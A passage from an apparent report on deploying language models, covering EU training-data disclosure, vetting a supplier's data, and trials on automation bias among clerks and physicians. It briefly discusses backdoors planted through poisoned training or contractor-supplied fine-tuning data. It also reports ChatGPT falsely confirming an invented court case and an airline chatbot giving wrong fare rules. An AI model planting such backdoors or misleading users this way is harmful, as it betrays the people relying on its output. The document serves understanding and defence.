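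Compliance has improved since then. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had published summaries by the time enforcement began in August 2026, but the researchers had trouble finding them. The lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now covers 80 summaries and still reports vague and incomplete information in them.

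Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks. (It dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August.)

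Signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI doesn't seem to make developers more open about their data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared the documentation of 39 models. Models from companies that had signed scored 45.1% on training data, while models from companies that hadn't signed scored 51.2%. The second group probably contained more models with openly published weights, so the gap doesn't mean that signing made companies more secretive.

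OpenAI, Google and Anthropic posted statements under the California law. Shen and colleagues describe OpenAI's as short and general, and Google's as brief and covering all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube. Anthropic's had the most detail, but Shen and colleagues thought none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

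Outsiders also can't easily check whether a developer's statement about its training data is true. Shen and colleagues distinguish showing that a developer used the data it listed from showing that it listed everything it used. The second is much harder because a tester has to guess what is missing. Even if a model reproduces a text, the whole text may not have been in its training data, because the model can combine fragments. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission will not audit the training content itself, although it can act on complaints.

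### What a deployer can do when the training data is hidden

A firm can start with the supplier's technical papers and training summary, then ask about whatever is missing. Questions about a method or a number are more useful than asking whether the data is high quality, because every supplier will say yes to that. The firm can test some of the answers on its own invoices.

| Part | Question for the supplier | Test on the firm's own cases |
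| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | How did you check labels, and what error rate did you find? | Compare the model's readings with a clerk's on random invoices |
| Coverage | Which languages and document types did you include, and in what shares? | Report accuracy separately for each language and layout |
| Duplication | How did you remove duplicates and public test questions? | Change the names and amounts on familiar sample invoices |
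| Freshness | When does the training data end? | Use invoices with recently changed tax rates |
| Provenance | Which training summary applies to our version of the model? | None, since answers can't establish where the data came from |
| Tampering | Who could add data, and how did you screen it? | Limited, since nobody outside knows the trigger |

The firm mainly needs to know whether the model reads its invoices correctly, so tests of the model's answers can replace much of the missing information about accuracy, coverage and freshness. Tests can't replace missing information about tampering, so the firm should limit the damage a compromised model could do, for example with the separate program that checks each payment against an approved list. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers audit their training data and warn that backdoors may be impossible to remove reliably.

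If a supplier refuses to answer, the firm can choose a model with better documentation or narrow its use of the supplier's model. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models, so a European firm may also be able to report missing documentation there.

The firm has full access to any data it adds itself. Suppose it plans to fine-tune a model on 2,000 of its past invoices. It should first set aside all the invoices from some suppliers for testing. If it split the invoices at random, nearly identical monthly bills would end up in both the training and test sets, and the test would overstate how well the model handles invoices from a new supplier.

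Next, two clerks can each label the same 200 invoices without seeing the other's answers, which shows how often the labels are doubtful. For the rest, the firm can use the method from Northcutt and colleagues. The firm trains a model on four fifths of the invoices, uses it to predict the labels of the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every invoice has a prediction. A clerk then checks the invoices where the prediction and the label disagree.

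The firm should also record who supplied each example, so that it can remove everything from one contributor and retrain the model. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often provide fine-tuning data and that an attacker could be among them, although nobody has closely studied how practical such an attack would be.

The firm can also run a small controlled experiment. If a vendor offers 5,000 extra labelled invoices, the firm can fine-tune the same model with and without them, using the same number of training steps, and compare the two versions on the invoices it set aside. Repeating this several times would show whether the difference exceeds the usual variation between runs. The experiment costs much less than training from scratch, and it measures the data's value for the firm's own use.

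Retrieval data need regular checks because they change after the system goes live. Outdated duplicates are a particular problem. If a search returns five passages and four are copies of last year's payment terms, the model may ignore the one with the current terms. A firm can give every document an owner and an expiry date, delete superseded copies, and search for documents that contradict each other.

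A monthly random sample would probably miss one false bank account among 10,000 entries. For entries that control payments, the firm should therefore have a second person confirm each change with the supplier, using contact details it already had on file.

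## Overconfidence among operators, in trials and in case reports

Most of the checks described so far end with a person, such as a clerk who reviews the doubtful invoices or a nurse who follows a link to the patient's record. Some of the calculations assumed that the clerk catches every error, but real reviewers miss some.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias produces commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Suppose the invoice reader gives the amount due as 1,000 euros, although the scan on the clerk's screen shows 1,200. A clerk who approves the 1,000 makes a commission error. If the system also flags suspicious invoices, a clerk who pays an obvious forgery because it has no flag makes an omission error.

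Psychologists studied both errors in aviation long before language models existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about two thirds followed the advice, although the gauges contradicted it.

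Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They connect automation bias with complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little, and explain both mainly by attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the machine's task competes with the others. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

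Experience seems to help somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real product misleads radiologists.

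### What a reviewer leaves behind

Suppose the model misreads 50 of 1,000 invoices and a clerk reviews every invoice. If the clerk catches 30% of the errors, 35 remain, compared with 10 if the clerk catches 80%. The table also includes a better model that misreads 20.

| Model's error rate | Share of errors the clerk catches | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
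| 2% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.4% |

A firm that switches to the better model could therefore end up with more wrong payments if the clerk had caught 80% of the old model's errors but relaxed and caught only 30% of the new one's. Such a large drop is an assumption, but people do tend to miss rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

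Reviewers can also introduce errors into correct outputs. A clerk who catches 80% of the first model's errors but wrongly changes 4% of its 950 correct readings adds 38 new errors to the 10 that remain. The total is 48, close to the 50 there would have been without a check.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports a 2026 trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. The researchers counted 12 of those 120 readings, or a tenth, in which a pathologist did harm by adopting the wrong prediction. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may have got some of those readings wrong without AI too.

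### How users judge a model's answers

A user who sees only a chatbot's answer has to guess from the wording how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants read questions with a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They could not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

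Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with ordinary explanations. The model's own confidence was also better than participants' judgments at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants overestimated accuracy less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

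The researchers tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all now old. They chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time would look badly overconfident on these questions, but the same expectation might be reasonable for everyday ones. The effect of explanation length depends less on the choice of questions, because the researchers measured it by comparing short and long explanations.

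### Physicians who received wrong advice

Most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants knew little about the subjects of the questions, whereas physicians can check a model's advice against their own knowledge. In summer 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

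Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the group given unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group given faulty ones for three of the six cases, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors did not affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the 73.3% average probably includes some who never saw the faulty advice.

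The trial had no group without AI, so it can't establish whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline, and correct advice raised it greatly. The 2025 trial also included no physicians who hadn't taken the course, so it can't establish how much the course helped.

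### When a citation seems to support the error

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After each answer, they saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI, though reconsidering alone seems unlikely to have added 12 points.

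The citations helped indicate whether the assistant was right. It answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the physicians who rated its citations thought at least one supported its answer, and 65.8% otherwise. But the citations also made its errors more persuasive. Among physicians who started with the right answer and then received a wrong one, those who saw no supporting citation kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

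These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random. The physicians judged whether the citations were supportive, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support in the source. The result is still a warning to deployers who add citations to make outputs easier to check, because a reviewer may find a passage on the right topic and not check whether it supports the output.

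The physicians also trusted the assistant too little. By the paper's counts, it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the physicians got right with its help. They kept 61 wrong answers after seeing the right one and gave up 17 right answers after seeing a wrong one, so they lost more correct answers through excessive doubt than through excessive trust. But one kind of error may harm patients more than the other, and a physician who always accepted the assistant's answer would catch none of its mistakes.

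Other medical trials show the same pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with ordinary references, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. Physicians using the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

### Evidence that the bias is smaller

Some studies find less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with AI recommendations in pathology, found it in about 7% of cases and concluded that it was probably not the main bias. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), which used case reports in endocrinology, physicians rarely gave up a correct diagnosis when the AI system was wrong.

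*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing the patient. If they had copied its assessments, their notes should have looked different from those of other physicians, but a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against rare errors, because a physician who wrongly followed the chatbot once in a hundred consultations would barely change the overall pattern of the notes.

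Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often the advice is wrong and how easily the reader can tell. Qazi and colleagues put errors into half the recommendations one group received, whereas the lung model was wrong in one reading out of 44. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check. A deployer can't take a general rate of automation bias from these trials and apply it to its own staff.

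### Users who misjudge their own work

People can also misjudge how much a model is helping them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

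METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the slowdown had probably disappeared. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back tasks they wanted to use it for, so the true saving was probably larger. The original slowdown can't be assumed to apply to current tools, but the original trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

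Fernandes and colleagues studied judgments of accuracy instead of speed in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2025). They had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about 3 points higher than earlier test-takers without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their results less accurately. The researchers did not teach anyone about AI, so this is only a correlation, but it gives reason to doubt that knowledge of the technology is enough to prevent overconfidence.

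Users know that models make mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic published the results of interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with more than 80,000 users of its Claude models. Unreliability was the concern users mentioned most often. The interviewees had chosen to use Claude and to answer, so they don't represent the public. People who worry about errors in general may still not check a particular answer. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about such errors, and the faulty advice still lowered their scores.

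### Deloitte and the courts

Pan and colleagues recount that in 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed the errors after the government published the report. Deloitte then issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars.

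Lawyers in many countries have relied on AI output without checking it independently. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. In 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The claimant had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with invented material.

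Unlike the errors in trials, the errors in these cases were not planted. They arose in ordinary work, under real deadlines, and had consequences, including a refund and court sanctions. They also passed through organisations, whereas a trial usually tests one person with one screen. The solicitor in London received the research from his own client and may not have thought of it as a machine's output. A firm that trains only the employees who use a model directly would miss someone in his position.

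Case reports cannot show how often errors occur, because nobody knows how many reports and court filings used a model without trouble. They are also a biased sample of errors, because a nonexistent book is easy to detect with a library catalogue, while a subtly wrong summary of a real court case may never be noticed. Case reports rarely establish what the person was thinking. The consultants may have trusted the references, or each may have assumed that a colleague had checked them. A trial can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time.

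Pan and colleagues also mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that training staff would not have prevented. The airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and he relied on it when he bought tickets. The correct rules were elsewhere on the airline's website. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the site against another.

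### Instruction and practice

Teaching people about a model's limits is the easiest remedy to provide and has the least evidence behind it. No trial described here compared physicians who had taken such a course with physicians who had not. The 14-point loss among physicians who had taken a 20-hour course does show that this much instruction does not make people immune.

Practice with real failures seems to work better than warnings alone. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. They told everyone that the aid could be wrong, but only half saw it make wrong diagnoses during training. That half checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and predates language models. For the invoice reader, the equivalent would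 be giving new clerks a few hundred past invoices, including some that the model misread, and telling them after each batch which errors they missed.

### Deciding before seeing the output

If a reviewer writes down an answer before seeing the model's, the model cannot influence that first judgment, and any disagreement is visible. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. In other versions, people had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less. In the endocrinology experiment, physicians were also more open to wrong suggestions that appeared early.

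Operators who decide on an answer before seeing the model's can still be misled by it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all decided first, yet they gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Deciding first also takes as much work as doing the task by hand, so a firm that wants to save its clerks' time could have them do it only for a random tenth of the invoices, or only for large payments.

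### Showing uncertainty

The best evidence for a remedy with a recent language model comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged the judgments of three models from different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

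That gain is about half the loss in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and may not be comparable. It is impossible to tell how much of it came from the benchmark figure and how much from the ratings. The ratings reminded physicians to be careful, but they also provided a second opinion. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so there was no particular reason for the three other models to make the same ones. Those models might share more of the errors ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green when the physician needed a warning.

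Confidence displays can also make users trust a model too little. If a model's confidence is badly calibrated and its correct answers often come with doubtful wording, users will discard some of them. People also learn to ignore warnings that often appear for no reason. Explaining a model's recommendations is not a substitute for showing its uncertainty. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

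### Planted errors and lighter workloads

Airports keep screeners alert by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and telling the screeners afterwards whether they noticed. A firm can do the same with invoices. If it plants 50 errors over several months and a clerk catches 40, the clerk's true catch rate on such errors is probably between 67% and 89%. Without planted errors, the firm would have to repeat the clerk's work to estimate that rate. The planted errors should resemble the model's mistakes, and the software has to remove them before the firm pays the invoices.

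Planting errors may also improve performance. In a 2007 follow-up to their search experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short sessions with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Similar trials with language-model output seem to be lacking. Clerks who expect planted errors may also trust the output too little and start to change correct readings, so the firm should count wrong corrections along with missed errors.

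The case for limiting workload rests mainly on older research, in which complacency appeared when people had several tasks to monitor. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure directly. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the bias more severe, because people moved closer to the AI's wrong output when they had less time. The experiment had few cases of the bias, so it could easily have missed a change in frequency.

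Sending the clerk only the flagged invoices reduces the workload most. At two minutes each, 135 flagged invoices take four and a half hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. But the clerk then never sees errors in unflagged invoices, which builds omission errors into the process. The monthly random check of accepted invoices would at least show how common these errors are.

On this evidence, a firm should start with an independent check whose result the clerk can see and practice on real errors, then plant errors to test whether these measures work. Instruction is still useful for explaining what the checks are for.

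### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers operators in its rules on AI literacy and human oversight. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required companies that develop or deploy AI systems to do what they could to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with one for itself and the member states to encourage companies to train their staff. Article 4 was amended in July 2026, so companies would need to check the amended wording before relying on either version. Neither version specifies how many errors a trained employee should be able to catch.

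The duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

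The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary invoice reader would probably not count as high-risk, but a hospital's diagnostic assistant may well. Awareness of automation bias alone would be weak protection there, since the physicians in the 2025 trial had already learned to evaluate AI output critically. The hospital would do better to measure how many wrong recommendations its physicians accept and how many correct ones they reject.
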